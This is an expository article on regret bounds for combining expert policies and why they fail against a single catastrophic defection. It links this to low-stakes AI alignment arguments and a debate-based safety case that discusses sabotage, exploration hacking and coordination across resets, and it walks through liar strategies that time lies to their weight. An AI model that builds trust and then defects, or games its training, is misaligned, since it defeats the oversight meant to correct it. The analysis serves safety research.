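# Regret bounds over expert policies and the risk of a single catastrophic defection

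## How expert policies are combined and what regret measures

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies algorithms that act repeatedly and receive feedback after each action. A decision-maker has several sources of advice, does not know which to trust, and must choose many times. Simple methods can do almost as well in total as the best source, even though the decision-maker does not know in advance which source that will be. The difference between the method's total performance and that of the best source is called regret, and a theorem that limits it is a regret bound. Regret bounds appeal to people who build systems from parts they only half trust, because a part that performs badly loses influence over time.

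An expert policy that performs well for a long time and then does one very harmful thing is a harder case. Whether a regret bound protects against this depends on what the bound measures.

### Rounds, experts, losses and weights

The process runs for T rounds. In each round, each of N experts recommends an action, and an algorithm called the learner picks one expert and follows its recommendation. An "expert" (or "expert policy") can be any source of advice, such as a person, a fixed rule, a forecasting model, or another learning algorithm. It need not be competent or honest.

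At the end of the round, each expert receives a loss that measures how badly its recommendation turned out, from 0 for a perfect result to 1 for the worst possible. The loss range is the gap between the smallest and largest possible losses in one round, which here is 1. In an example from *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (Neuteboom, 2020), an expert that puts the chance of rain at 0.8 receives a loss of 0.8 if the day stays dry.

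The learner assigns each expert a weight, which is the probability of following that expert in a given round. The weights add up to 1, so the learner's expected loss in a round is the weighted average of the experts' losses.

One reason for a learner to choose among experts at random is that always following the one with the best record so far can lead to much larger losses than either expert's. *Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses Using the Follow Perturbed Leader Algorithm* (V'yugin, 2018) gives a small example with two experts. In the opening round, the first expert loses ½ and the second loses nothing. After that, their losses alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0 for the first expert and 1 for the second, so the expert in the lead always loses 1 in the next round. Over the next six rounds, a learner that follows the leader loses 6, while the experts' totals for the whole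 game are 3.5 and 3.

A cleverer deterministic rule does not help either. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) describes an opponent who can predict which of two experts the learner will choose, and gives that expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After T rounds, the learner has lost T, while the better expert has lost at most T/2. Choosing at random removes the problem, provided the opponent must set each round's losses before seeing which expert the learner has drawn.

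### The Hedge algorithm

The standard method is Hedge. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, posed the problem as one of dividing resources among options in a worst-case setting, and adapted to it a rule that Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had devised for prediction. The same procedure goes by the names "exponential weights" and "multiplicative weights", partly because people in different fields use the same idea, as the survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012) points out. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) needs only six lines of pseudocode for it. In words:

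1. Give each of the N experts a weight of 1/N.
2. Draw one expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follow it.
3. Observe the losses of all the experts, including those the learner did not follow.
4. Multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss).
5. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1 again, and go back to step 2.

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718. The learning rate η (eta) is a positive number that the designer chooses, and it sets how sharply the factor falls as the loss grows. The factor is 1 when the loss is 0 and below 1 for any positive loss.

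Here is one update with three experts. It uses η = 0.5, which is much larger than anyone would use over a long run, so that the change is visible.

| Expert | Weight before | Loss | exp(−0.5 × loss) | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.412 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.819 | 0.273 | 0.338 |
| C | 0.333 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.202 | 0.250 |

Now suppose that in the next round A loses 1 and the other two lose nothing. The new weights are 0.299 for A, 0.403 for B and 0.299 for C. A and C have equal weights again, although C's bad round came earlier. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so an expert's weight always depends only on the experts' total losses so far, not on when those losses occurred.

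### Regret and its bound

Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. Over the two rounds above, the learner's expected loss was 0.467 and then 0.412, for a total of 0.879. The best expert, B, lost 0.4, so the regret is 0.479.

Orabona traces the concept of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. Savage disliked the word "regret" because he found it "charged with emotion". Orabona credits James Hannan with the first algorithm for repeated games whose average regret goes to zero, in 1957. Researchers now call such an algorithm "no-regret", which is misleading because only the regret *per round* goes to zero. The total may keep growing forever, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

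For Hedge the result is this. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, and the designer sets η = √(8 ln N / T), then the expected regret is at most

√(T ln N / 2),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Neuteboom credits this form to Freund and Schapire, and Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sets it as an exercise. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the small regret of exponential weights "perhaps the most fundamental result in online learning".

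For the proof, we omit step 5 of the algorithm, which only rescales the weights, and give every expert an initial weight of 1 instead of 1/N. The sum of the weights, W, therefore starts at N.

1. In each round W shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). For losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma puts this factor at no more than exp(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the learner's expected loss in the round. So whenever the learner does badly, W falls a good deal.
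2. Over T rounds the factors multiply. At the end W is at most N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the learner's expected total loss.
3. W is a sum of positive numbers, so it is at least as large as the weight of the best expert alone. That weight is exp(−ηL*), where L* is the best expert's total loss.
4. Putting the two limits together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
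5. The first term falls as η rises and the second term grows. They are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), and their sum is then √(T ln N / 2).

One can read (ln N)/η as the part of the regret bound that comes from not knowing at the start which expert is best, and ηT/8 as the part that comes from reacting to every round.

No other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The argument in Seldin assigns each expert a loss of 0 or 1 by a coin flip in every round. Any learner then loses T/2 on average. The luckiest of the N experts loses less, by an average amount that approaches the same √(T ln N / 2) as N and T grow.

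### The running example

With N = 10 experts, T = 10,000 rounds and ordinary losses between 0 and 1, the regret bound is √(10,000 × 2.303 / 2), or about 107, which is 0.011 per round. The learning rate is about 0.043. If the best expert loses 500 in total, the learner's expected loss is at most about 607, out of a possible 10,000. If fair coin flips determined the experts' losses, the best of the ten would beat the average by about 77 through luck alone, so the bound has little slack.

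At this learning rate, Hedge changes the weights slowly. The maximum loss of 1 in a single round reduces an expert's weight by about 4 percent before rescaling. An expert's total loss has to exceed a rival's by about 16 before the expert has half the rival's weight.

The bound also grows slowly with the number of experts, N, because it depends on N only through ln N. Going from ten experts to 1,000 raises it from 107 to 186. A designer who does not know T in advance can shrink η over time, and Seldin gives a bound of √(T ln N) for this case, or about 152 with ten experts.

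### When the learner sees only one loss

Step 3 of Hedge requires the learner to find out how every expert would have done, including those whose advice it ignored. An investor can do this because tomorrow's prices of all the stocks will be public, but a doctor who gives a patient one treatment never learns how that patient would have fared on another. Seldin uses these examples for "full information" and "bandit" feedback respectively. The term "bandit" comes from the slot machine.

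Exp3 handles the bandit case by running Hedge on estimated losses. After each round, it divides the loss of the expert it followed by the probability of following that expert, and uses the result as that expert's estimated loss. Every other expert's estimate is zero. Suppose Exp3 follows an expert with probability 0.1, and that expert would lose 0.6 in a given round. The estimate is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages to the true loss of 0.6, though any single estimate is far off.

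The noise raises the regret bound. Seldin and the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) both show that the expected regret of Exp3 is at most √(2TN ln N). In the running example, that is about 679, or 0.068 per round. The survey also proves that regret of order √(TN) is unavoidable with this kind of feedback.

When the experts are policies that choose among a small number K of actions, the learner can do better than this, because one observed loss gives information about every expert that recommended the same action. Exp4, a variant for that setting, has the bound √(2TK ln N). With ten experts and two actions, the bound is about 303.

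All these figures are averages over the learner's random choices. A single run can be worse, and with plain Exp3 it can be much worse, because the estimates divide by probabilities that may be tiny. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* describes a modified version, Exp3.P, with a limit on regret that holds for all but a chosen fraction of runs. For the running example, with a 1 percent chance that the limit fails, the formula gives about 4,280. This is still a meaningful guarantee because the maximum possible regret is 10,000, but it is much higher than the earlier figure of 679.

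### What is strong about the guarantee, and its three qualifications

The Hedge bound requires no assumption about where the losses come from, whereas most guarantees in statistics do require one about the data, typically that future cases resemble past ones. The only randomness in the proof is the learner's own. The losses may drift or jump, or even be chosen by an enemy who knows the algorithm and wants it to fail. For this reason, the literature calls whatever sets the losses an "adversary", whether or not anyone hostile is involved. An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses in advance, while an adaptive one may let them depend on everything the learner has done so far. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that the ordinary definition of regret loses much of its meaning against an adaptive adversary, and proposes "policy regret"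 as a replacement.

Hedge is still used because it is this general. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) uses it as a building block and proves Hedge's bound again, taking some care over the scale of the rewards. Scale is one of three things that qualify the guarantee.

The bound limits total regret, which in the running example is at most 107 over 10,000 rounds. The figure of 0.011 per round is an average and does not describe any particular round. A learner could match the best expert for 9,900 rounds, lose 1 more than that expert in each of the last 100, and still be within the bound.

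Regret is also relative to the available experts. If all ten lose 0.9 in every round, a learner that loses 9,107 still meets the guarantee. A learner that takes a disastrous action incurs no regret in that round if all ten experts recommended it.

Finally, the bound assumes a known loss range. The first step of the proof assumed that no loss exceeds 1. If losses can be larger, the designer has to know the size of their range to set η, and the bound grows in proportion to that range.

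V'yugin notes that most work in the field assumes losses are bounded in advance, and proves what can happen when they are not. For any learner with two experts, an adversary can assign a loss in each round to an expert the learner follows with probability at least one half, and make that loss many times larger than all earlier losses combined. The learner's expected regret then stays close to or above half the total of all losses, however long the game lasts. More experience does not help, because each new loss far outweighs the earlier ones.

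### One expert that defects

V'yugin's construction needs an enormous loss in every round. A more realistic worry needs only one.

An expert defects when, after building up a good record, it commits a harmful act timed to do the most damage. A loss is catastrophic if it is so large or irreversible that later good rounds cannot make up for it. This inability to recover matters because regret adds up losses as if they were all comparable, and so treats a bad round as something that good rounds can offset.

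In the running example, nine of the ten experts are ordinary. The tenth gives advice as good as any other expert's for 5,000 rounds, but in round 5,001 it recommends an action that causes a loss of 1,000,000 if the learner takes it. That loss is 100 times the most the learner could lose over 10,000 ordinary rounds, and more than 9,000 times the regret bound of 107.

After such a loss, Hedge would multiply the expert's weight by exp(−0.043 × 1,000,000), which is effectively zero, and the learner would never follow that expert again. But Hedge updates the weights only after the learner has drawn an expert. Whether the learner suffers the loss therefore depends on a single random draw in round 5,001, with odds that reflect the expert's 5,000 rounds of good behaviour. How much protection, if any, does the regret guarantee give in that round?

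## Put the cost of the worst single decision into the bound

The guarantee of 107 does not cover round 5,001, where the defecting expert's action causes a loss of B = 1,000,000. Anyone relying on the bound has to recalculate it for a loss range of that size, and the result is too large to rule out any outcome.

### How the bound grows with the loss range

When losses run from 0 to B, the term η²/8 in the proof of the Hedge bound becomes η²B²/8, and the limit on regret becomes

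(ln N)/η + ηB²T/8.

The best choice of η is now √(8 ln N / T) / B, which gives a bound of B√(T ln N / 2), or about 107 million in the running example. But with one catastrophe in 10,000 rounds, no learner can lose more than 1,000,000 + 9,999, or about 1.01 million, so even a learner that followed the defecting expert in every round would satisfy the bound.

The new learning rate is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is so small that the learner hardly learns. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds one expert loses nothing and the other nine lose 1 per round. With the ordinary rate of 0.043, Hedge soon settles on the good expert and loses about 54 in total. With the tiny rate, the good expert's weight rises only from 0.1 to 0.10004, and the learner loses about 9,000. Even the catastrophe cuts the defecting expert's weight by only about 4 percent, so the learner still follows that expert in almost one round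 in ten.

If a designer kept the ordinary learning rate, the learner would learn at a normal pace but without a guarantee. *Scale-Free Online Learning* (Orabona and Pál, 2016) points out that an algorithm tuned to an assumed maximum loss has no regret bound once a loss exceeds that maximum, and that an adversary who exceeds it can make the regret arbitrarily large.

Part of the 107 million comes from treating every round as if it could be the catastrophic one. If the designer knew that one round had a range of B and all the others a range of 1, the same proof would give a bound of √(ln N × S / 2), where S is the sum of the squared ranges. That is about 1.07 million, which is still more than the learner could lose.

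### Whether finer bounds escape

In *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008) call the bound above "zero-order" because it depends only on the number of rounds and the maximum size of a loss. A second-order bound depends mainly on a sum of squared losses that actually occurred, so one outlier does not increase the amount the bound allows for every other round.

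The prod algorithm multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − η × loss, whereas Hedge multiplies it by exp(−η × loss). With the right η, prod's regret is at most the larger of 2√(Q ln N) and 4M ln N, where Q is an upper bound on the best expert's sum of squared losses and M is an upper bound on the size of any single loss by any expert. In the running example, the best expert is not the one that defects, so Q is at most 10,000 and the first term is at most about 303, which would be a useful guarantee on its own. But M is 1,000,000, so the second term, and therefore the bound, is about 9.2 million.

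The large term arises because the proof requires η to be at most 1/(2M), so that no single loss can more than halve a weight. With M at a million, 10,000 ordinary losses of 1 lower an expert's weight by only half a percent before rescaling. Like Hedge, the algorithm learns slowly here because its learning rate is tiny.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also give a version of Hedge that does not require the range in advance. Its bound is about 18 million in the running example, of which 15 million comes from terms that depend only on the largest range. Later work sharpened the main term without removing the dependence on the largest range. In *Impossible Tuning Made Possible* (2021), the main term depends only on the best expert's own losses, but a lower-order term, which grows more slowly as the rounds accumulate, still contains the largest range of any expert. When one loss is 100 times everything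 else put together, the lower-order term dominates the bound. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) bounds regret against each expert separately, and it also assumes losses within a fixed range.

Scale-free algorithms don't require a guess at B. Multiplying all the losses by the same positive number doesn't change their decisions. *Improved Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits with Unbounded Losses* (2023) credits AdaHedge with the first scale-free regret bound for experts. Orabona explains that AdaHedge, a variation of Hedge, adapts to the losses without any prior information on their range. This improves on tuning to B because the learner can learn at a normal pace for 5,000 rounds, but it still can't tell how large B is until a loss that large arrives.

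The regret of a scale-free algorithm is still proportional to the largest loss. For a generalisation of AdaHedge, Orabona and Pál prove a bound that comes to about 8 million in the running example. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. For any algorithm and any list of loss sizes, one for each round, some sequence of losses with those sizes produces a regret of at least 0.707 times the square root of the sum of their squares. With 9,999 ones and a single 1,000,000, that is about 707,000. The theorem allows negative losses and allows several experts to incur the large one, so it covers more than a lone defector, but a single huge entry in the list is enough to make the lower bound large.

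A scale-free rule can also give the defecting expert too much weight after the catastrophe. SOLO FTRL, another algorithm in the same paper, divides each expert's total loss by a number that grows with the largest losses so far. After the catastrophe that number is about a million, so the defecting expert's extra loss of a million shrinks to roughly 1. By the paper's formula, a learner with ten experts would still follow that expert in about 4 percent of later rounds.

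Multi-scale bounds avoid this problem, but they require knowing each expert's range in advance, which is a demanding condition. *Multi-scale Online Learning and its Applications to Online Auctions* (Bubeck, Devanur and colleagues, 2017) gives each expert its own range and proves that the regret against an expert grows only with that expert's range. The paper applies this to pricing, where each possible price is an expert. The seller knows every range in advance because a price of 5 can never earn more than 5 from one sale.

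If nine experts have a range of 1 and the tenth has a range of 1,000,000, the regret against any of the nine is at most a constant times 401. The algorithm achieves this by starting each expert with a weight inversely proportional to its range. The tenth expert starts with a weight of one in ten million, so a loss of 1,000,000 from that expert adds only 0.1 to the algorithm's loss on average. The algorithm also divides each result by the expert's range before updating, so a run of ordinary good rounds barely raises the tenth expert's weight.

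| Type of bound | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge tuned to B | B√(T ln N / 2) | 107 million |
| Second-order, range unknown | 2√(S ln N) + 4B ln N + 6B | 18 million |
| Scale-free | 5.3√(S ln N) | 8 million |
| Multi-scale, against an ordinary expert | constant × √(T ln(NB)) | constant × 401 |
| *Most the learner can lose* | B + T − 1 | 1.01 million |

With this protection, the learner makes almost no use of the tenth expert, even if it is the best of the ten. If following that expert would have reduced the loss by half a point in every round, the learner's total loss is about 5,000 points higher than it could have been. The protection also requires full information. When the learner sees only the loss of the expert it followed, the bound that Bubeck and colleagues prove for the nine ordinary experts rises to about 1.6 million before constant factors, and they show that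 no algorithm can do much better in general.

The designer must also know which experts are dangerous. An expert's range depends on what it could do, not on what it has done so far. If each of the ten experts might recommend the catastrophic action, all ten have a range of 1,000,000 and the multi-scale bound is as uninformative as the others.

### Losses with no known limit

V'yugin's analysis covers the case where losses have no known maximum. Regret per round means little there, because a single round can outweigh the rest, so V'yugin divides regret by the volume of the game. The volume after t rounds is a starting constant plus the sum of each round's largest absolute loss among the experts. The scaled fluctuation of a round is that round's largest absolute loss divided by the volume up to and including that round, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

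Suppose that in the running example the largest ordinary loss is 1 in every round and the starting constant is zero. After round 5,000 the volume is then 5,000, and the fluctuation in that round is 0.0002. In round 5,001 the volume rises to 1,005,000 and the fluctuation rises to 0.995.

V'yugin's positive theorem concerns games in which the fluctuation tends to zero while the volume grows without limit. The algorithm adds random noise to each expert's record and follows whichever then looks best. If the fluctuation in round t never exceeds γ(t), a function that falls to zero and that the designer knows in advance, expected regret becomes a vanishing share of the volume. For losses that are never negative, the regret is at most

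2√((2 + ε)(1 + ln N)) × the sum over all rounds of √γ(t) × (the largest loss in round t),

where ε is any positive number.

A single defection does not violate the theorem's conditions. If every later loss is ordinary, the fluctuation falls again and the limit holds. But γ(5,001) has to be at least 0.995, so that round alone adds more than 5 million to the bound. The loss's share of the volume also shrinks very slowly. With ordinary losses of 1, about 100 million rounds must pass before a loss of 1,000,000 makes up only 1 percent of the volume. This kind of guarantee relies on later rounds to dilute the damage, and they cannot do that for a catastrophic loss.

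Proposition 1 in the same paper is the exact form of the construction described earlier, with an enormous loss in every round. For any ε between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep the fluctuation at 1 − ε or more and the expected regret at no less than (1 − ε)/2 of the volume. The proof, for two experts, is short:

1. Start with a volume of 1. Before each round, call the current volume v.
2. Find an expert that the learner will follow with probability at least one half. Give that expert a loss of M = 4v/ε and the other a loss of zero.
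3. The learner's expected loss in this round is at least M/2.
4. The other expert's total loss is at most v, because it lost nothing this time. The regret is therefore at least M/2 − v, which equals (2/ε − 1)v.
5. The new volume is v + M, or (1 + 4/ε)v. Dividing the regret by the new volume gives (2 − ε)/(4 + ε), which is at least (1 − ε)/2. The fluctuation is M/(v + M), which is at least 1 − ε.

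(The printed proof puts the loss on the other expert in step 2. This is a slip, since step 3 needs the loss to fall on the expert that the learner favours.)

With ε = 0.1, each loss is 40 times the volume before it, and after ten rounds the volume exceeds 10¹⁶. No realistic system faces losses that grow this fast, so the proposition is weak evidence about an expert that defects once.

A single enormous loss can force any learner's regret to at least 100,000, more than 900 times the original bound. Suppose all ten experts have identical losses except in round 5,001. The learner's weights add up to 1, so at least one expert has a weight of 0.1 or more in that round, and the adversary makes that expert the defector. The learner's expected extra loss is then at least B/N, or 100,000. The other nine experts avoid this loss entirely, so all of it counts as regret. The more weight the defecting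 expert has built up, the larger the regret.

*Prediction with Expert Advice in Games with Unbounded One-Step Gains* (V'yugin, 2008) suggests that good learning makes the exposure worse. The paper considers gains rather than losses. Suppose a learner choosing between two experts always ends up with at least 99 percent of the better one's total when gains are bounded. Then some game with unbounded gains repeatedly leaves it with barely more than 1 percent, whereas a learner that ignores the evidence and tosses a coin between the experts always gets at least half. The first learner does well with bounded gains because it comes to follow a consistent leader almost all the time, so the adversary can give an enormous gain to the expert the learner rarely follows. With losses, the adversary would instead give an enormous loss to the expert the learner usually follows.

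### Zero regret in a catastrophe

Regret leaves out any harm that the best expert would also have caused, so it can fall as the danger rises. Suppose the learner gives each of the ten experts a weight of 0.1, and some of them recommend the catastrophic action in round 5,001. The expected regret from that round is 100,000 if one expert recommends it and 900,000 if nine do. If all ten do, the regret is zero, even though the learner is certain to lose 1,000,000.

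The same problem arises when the experts defect at different times. Suppose each of the ten experts defects once, in a different round, and they are otherwise identical. Every expert, including the best one, then incurs a catastrophic loss of 1,000,000. A learner that keeps equal weights throughout has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe in each of those ten rounds, so it expects to suffer one in total. Its expected regret is again zero, and a designer who measured only regret would conclude that the system was performing perfectly.

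Adding experts does not help if they all share the fault that causes the defection. Comparison with the best expert is useful only if at least one expert stays safe throughout, and the regret bound holds whether or not such an expert exists.

### The case for regret bounds when stakes are low

If a large enough loss from one decision makes a regret bound meaningless, the bound should be useful when the maximum loss is small enough. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano built an argument on this idea in 2021. He calls a situation "low-stakes" if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts.

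The formal condition starts from the value of a single decision. Let U(y) be the expected total value if an AI system outputs y now and then behaves as intended ever after. Two numbers describe the stakes:

- ρ (rho) is the largest possible difference in U between two outputs at any one step.
- k, the latency, is the number of steps that pass before the developers can retrain the system on what it has just done.

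The goal is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what a fully aligned system would achieve over T steps, where O(·) hides a constant factor. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same condition and calls a setting low-stakes when ρk is small relative to the total value at stake.

U includes everything that follows from an output, so irreversible harm counts in full towards ρ. For the same reason, the total shortfall is exactly the sum of one gap per decision, where each gap measures the loss from that decision assuming all later ones go well. An ordinary regret bound can then limit this sum.

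Under this condition, retraining is enough if the training objective rewards the right things. The system may behave badly on unfamiliar inputs for a while, but its behaviour improves once the developers collect the new cases and retrain it. They do not have to foresee every dangerous input, because finding them by experience does little total harm. The condition requires that the system cannot corrupt its own training or seize resources before the developers retrain it.

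With ρ = 1, k = 1 and T = 10,000, the formula gives 100 before constants, close to the ordinary Hedge bound. A latency of 100 steps raises it to 10,000, the most the system could lose, so slow retraining can make the guarantee useless even when no single decision can do much harm. With ρ = 1,000,000 and k = 1, the formula gives 100 million. The low-stakes argument and the objection to regret bounds use the same calculation and differ only in the value of ρ.

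Low stakes alone do not make a system safe, because retraining corrects only the errors that the training objective penalizes. Christiano gives the example of a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. An AI system could still do great damage there if people did not understand what each step was for.

### From convex losses to neural networks

The regret bound behind the argument is a theorem about convex losses. A loss function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. On such a function, the slope at the current parameter setting limits how much better any other setting could be. The proof of the regret bound uses this limit to analyze stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time in the direction that reduces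 the loss. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the slope can be zero at a setting far worse than the best one, and the proof fails.

Hedge with ten fixed experts does not have this problem, because the learner's expected loss is a weighted average of the experts' losses. The theorem therefore applies as it stands to a developer who routes tasks among ten frozen models, but not to one who keeps retraining a single model.

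Christiano acknowledges the gap and gives reasons to expect a similar bound anyway. If training fails to find the best possible network, it handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. A satisfactory alignment method already needs an argument that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. In practice, networks that do badly on new data usually improve after training on it.

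These are reasonable grounds for expecting retraining to work on average in ordinary conditions, but they are weaker for a model that influences its own training. Buhl and colleagues describe "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. Gradient descent can then settle on behaviour that only appears to be the best available. Their argument depends on evidence that this has not happened, and they write that they do not yet know how to get it.

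### A safety case that assumes low stakes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, shows how heavily a safety case can depend on the low-stakes assumption. It concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and it focuses mainly on the danger of sabotage, such as a paper with faked results.

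The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Its training uses debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a judge that imitates human judgement decides the winner. Debate also evaluates every action during use, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps. A separate checking model also debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

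The argument allows the agent an error rate of ε and assumes that every error is as harmful as possible. The remaining steps are to show that effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and that the agent cannot commit that many in one session. Suppose a session has 1,000 actions and each goes wrong independently with probability 0.001. The chance of at least one bad action is 63 percent, and the chance of ten or more is about one in ten million. The setup therefore looks very safe if sabotage takes ten bad actions, but it fails in most sessions if one is enough.

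That calculation optimistically assumes that errors are independent. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 such sessions allows 100 bad actions, and a defecting agent could take them all in one session. The argument therefore works only if the error rate holds within each session, which depends on retraining fast enough to catch the change in behavior. Buhl and colleagues also note that copies of the same underlying system might coordinate across sessions despite the resets.

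The continuous form of their claim is a regret bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, so the average loss per decision settles near ρε′ instead of zero. With ρ = 1 and an error rate of 1 percent, the term is 100 over 10,000 decisions. With ρ = 1,000,000, keeping it at 100 would require an error rate of one in 100 million.

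Buhl and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the argument works only where it takes many bad actions to cause unacceptable harm, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not meet that condition. They hope that earlier systems, in carefully restricted settings, will meet it and can help with the research that later systems will require.

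## Calculate how much weight an expert holds when it defects

None of the practical regret bounds says anything useful about round 5,001, but the expected damage in that round is easy to calculate directly, because an expert's weight is the probability that the learner follows it:

expected cost of a defection = the defecting expert's weight × the loss.

This holds for any rule that sets weights, whatever its regret bound. If several experts recommend the harmful action in the same round, their weights add up. A learner that divides a budget among the experts is certain to lose the amount that a learner drawing one expert at random loses on average. With a weight of 0.1 on the defecting expert, the first loses 100,000 every time, and the second loses 1,000,000 one time in ten.

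### A good record raises the cost

Under Hedge, the weight depends only on how far the expert is ahead. If the other N − 1 experts have equal records and the defecting expert's total loss is lower than theirs by G, its weight is

1 / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(−ηG)).

An expert that has matched the other nine has G = 0 and a weight of 0.1, so the expected loss from its defection is 100,000. Now suppose it has instead lost 0.05 per round while the others lost 0.1. With η = 0.043, its weight grows as follows.

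| Rounds before the defection | Lead G | Weight | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.49 | 490,000 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.89 | 890,000 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 0.9998 | 999,800 |

Shifting weight to the better expert saves the learner about 196 points over the 5,000 rounds, compared with following any of the other nine. But it also makes a loss of 1,000,000 in the next round nearly certain.

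By the same formula, Hedge filters out dangerous experts that are bad at their ordinary work but gives the most weight to those that are good at it. If a dangerous expert loses 0.15 per round, it trails by 250 after 5,000 rounds. Its weight is then about 2.4 in a million, and the expected loss from its defection is 2.4. An expert has to trail by about 160 before this expected loss falls below the original regret bound of 107.

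The update after the defection removes the defecting expert's weight and leaves each of the other nine with 0.111, but by then the learner has almost certainly incurred the loss of a million. In the one case in 5,000 where the learner drew a different expert, it still observes the loss the defecting expert's advice would have caused, so the update removes that expert's weight anyway. A learner with bandit feedback would not observe that loss, and the expert would keep its weight.

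### Experts that lie throughout the game

A few papers study how a hostile expert can harm such a learner. In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) consider a learner with two experts who predict a binary outcome. The honest expert is right with probability μ in each round, independently of earlier rounds. The malicious expert knows μ and the true outcome, and tries to maximize the learner's total loss. After each round, the learner multiplies the weight of any expert that was wrong by ε, which is between 0 and 1 and corresponds to exp(−η) in Hedge. The learner's loss in a round is the fraction of the total weight held by experts that were wrong, so it never exceeds 1.

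A learner that followed only the honest expert would lose 1 − μ per round on average, or 0.10 if μ = 0.9. The paper proves that if a malicious expert fixes its whole plan in advance, it cannot raise the learner's long-run average loss above 1 − μ, and that lying in every round is close to the best such plan.

Constant lying does so little because the liar loses weight each time the honest expert contradicts a lie. Take ε = 1/2 and equal starting weights. The first time this happens, the learner loses 0.5 and the liar's weight drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The second time, the learner loses 1/3 and the weight drops to 1/5, and the third time the learner loses 1/5. These losses add up to about 1.26 however long the game lasts. Over 10,000 rounds, the honest expert makes about 1,000 mistakes and the learner loses about 1,001.

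Building a record first does not help this liar much either. Suppose it tells the truth for 8,100 rounds and then starts lying. The honest expert makes about 810 mistakes during the truthful rounds, and the learner avoids nearly all of them by following the liar. Once the lying starts, the liar's lead shrinks by 0.9 per round on average, so it lasts for about 900 rounds, and the learner loses close to 1 in each. In the final 1,000 rounds the learner follows the honest expert and loses about 100. Its total loss is again about 1,000. The extra loss from the lies cancels what the learner saved during the truthful rounds, and it can't exceed that saving because no lie adds more than 1 to the loss.

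Etesami and colleagues describe a plan for games of limited length that does slightly better than constant lying. The expert alternates lies and truths in the first half and lies throughout the second. A lie lowers the liar's weight when the honest expert is right, and a truth raises it when the honest expert is wrong, so with μ = 0.9 it takes nine truths to make up for one lie. In games of 10 to 26 rounds, for which they could find the best plan, this one came very close to it. Its advantage over constant lying grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

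*Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) interprets the theorem as showing that the malicious expert gains nothing from its extra power. Others conclude from the same theorem that the multiplicative rule is not robust, because a naive liar can do almost as much harm as a clever one. That conclusion is hard to accept when the harm barely exceeds what the honest expert's own mistakes would have caused.

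### A liar that watches its own weight

The result changes when the malicious expert can choose each prediction after seeing everything so far. Bayraktar and colleagues show that the expert can then raise the learner's average loss above 1 − μ, though never above 1 − μ² in the long run. For μ = 0.9, these figures are 0.10 and 0.19.

Their strategy uses only two weights. With ε = 1/2, the expert lies whenever its weight is 1/2 and tells the truth whenever its weight is 1/3:

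1. At weight 1/2 it lies. With probability 0.9 the honest expert is right, so the learner loses 0.5 and the liar's weight falls to 1/3. With probability 0.1 both experts are wrong, so the learner loses 1 and the weights stay the same.
2. At weight 1/3 it tells the truth. With probability 0.9 both experts are right and nothing changes. With probability 0.1 the honest expert is wrong, so the learner loses 2/3 and the liar's weight returns to 1/2.

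In the long run, the liar spends 10 percent of rounds at weight 1/2, where the learner's expected loss is 0.55, and 90 percent at weight 1/3, where the loss is 0.067. The learner's average loss is therefore 0.115 per round, or about 1,150 over 10,000 rounds, which is 150 more than if it had followed the honest expert throughout. The liar is wrong in 10 percent of rounds, as often as the honest expert, so their error rates alone would not distinguish them.

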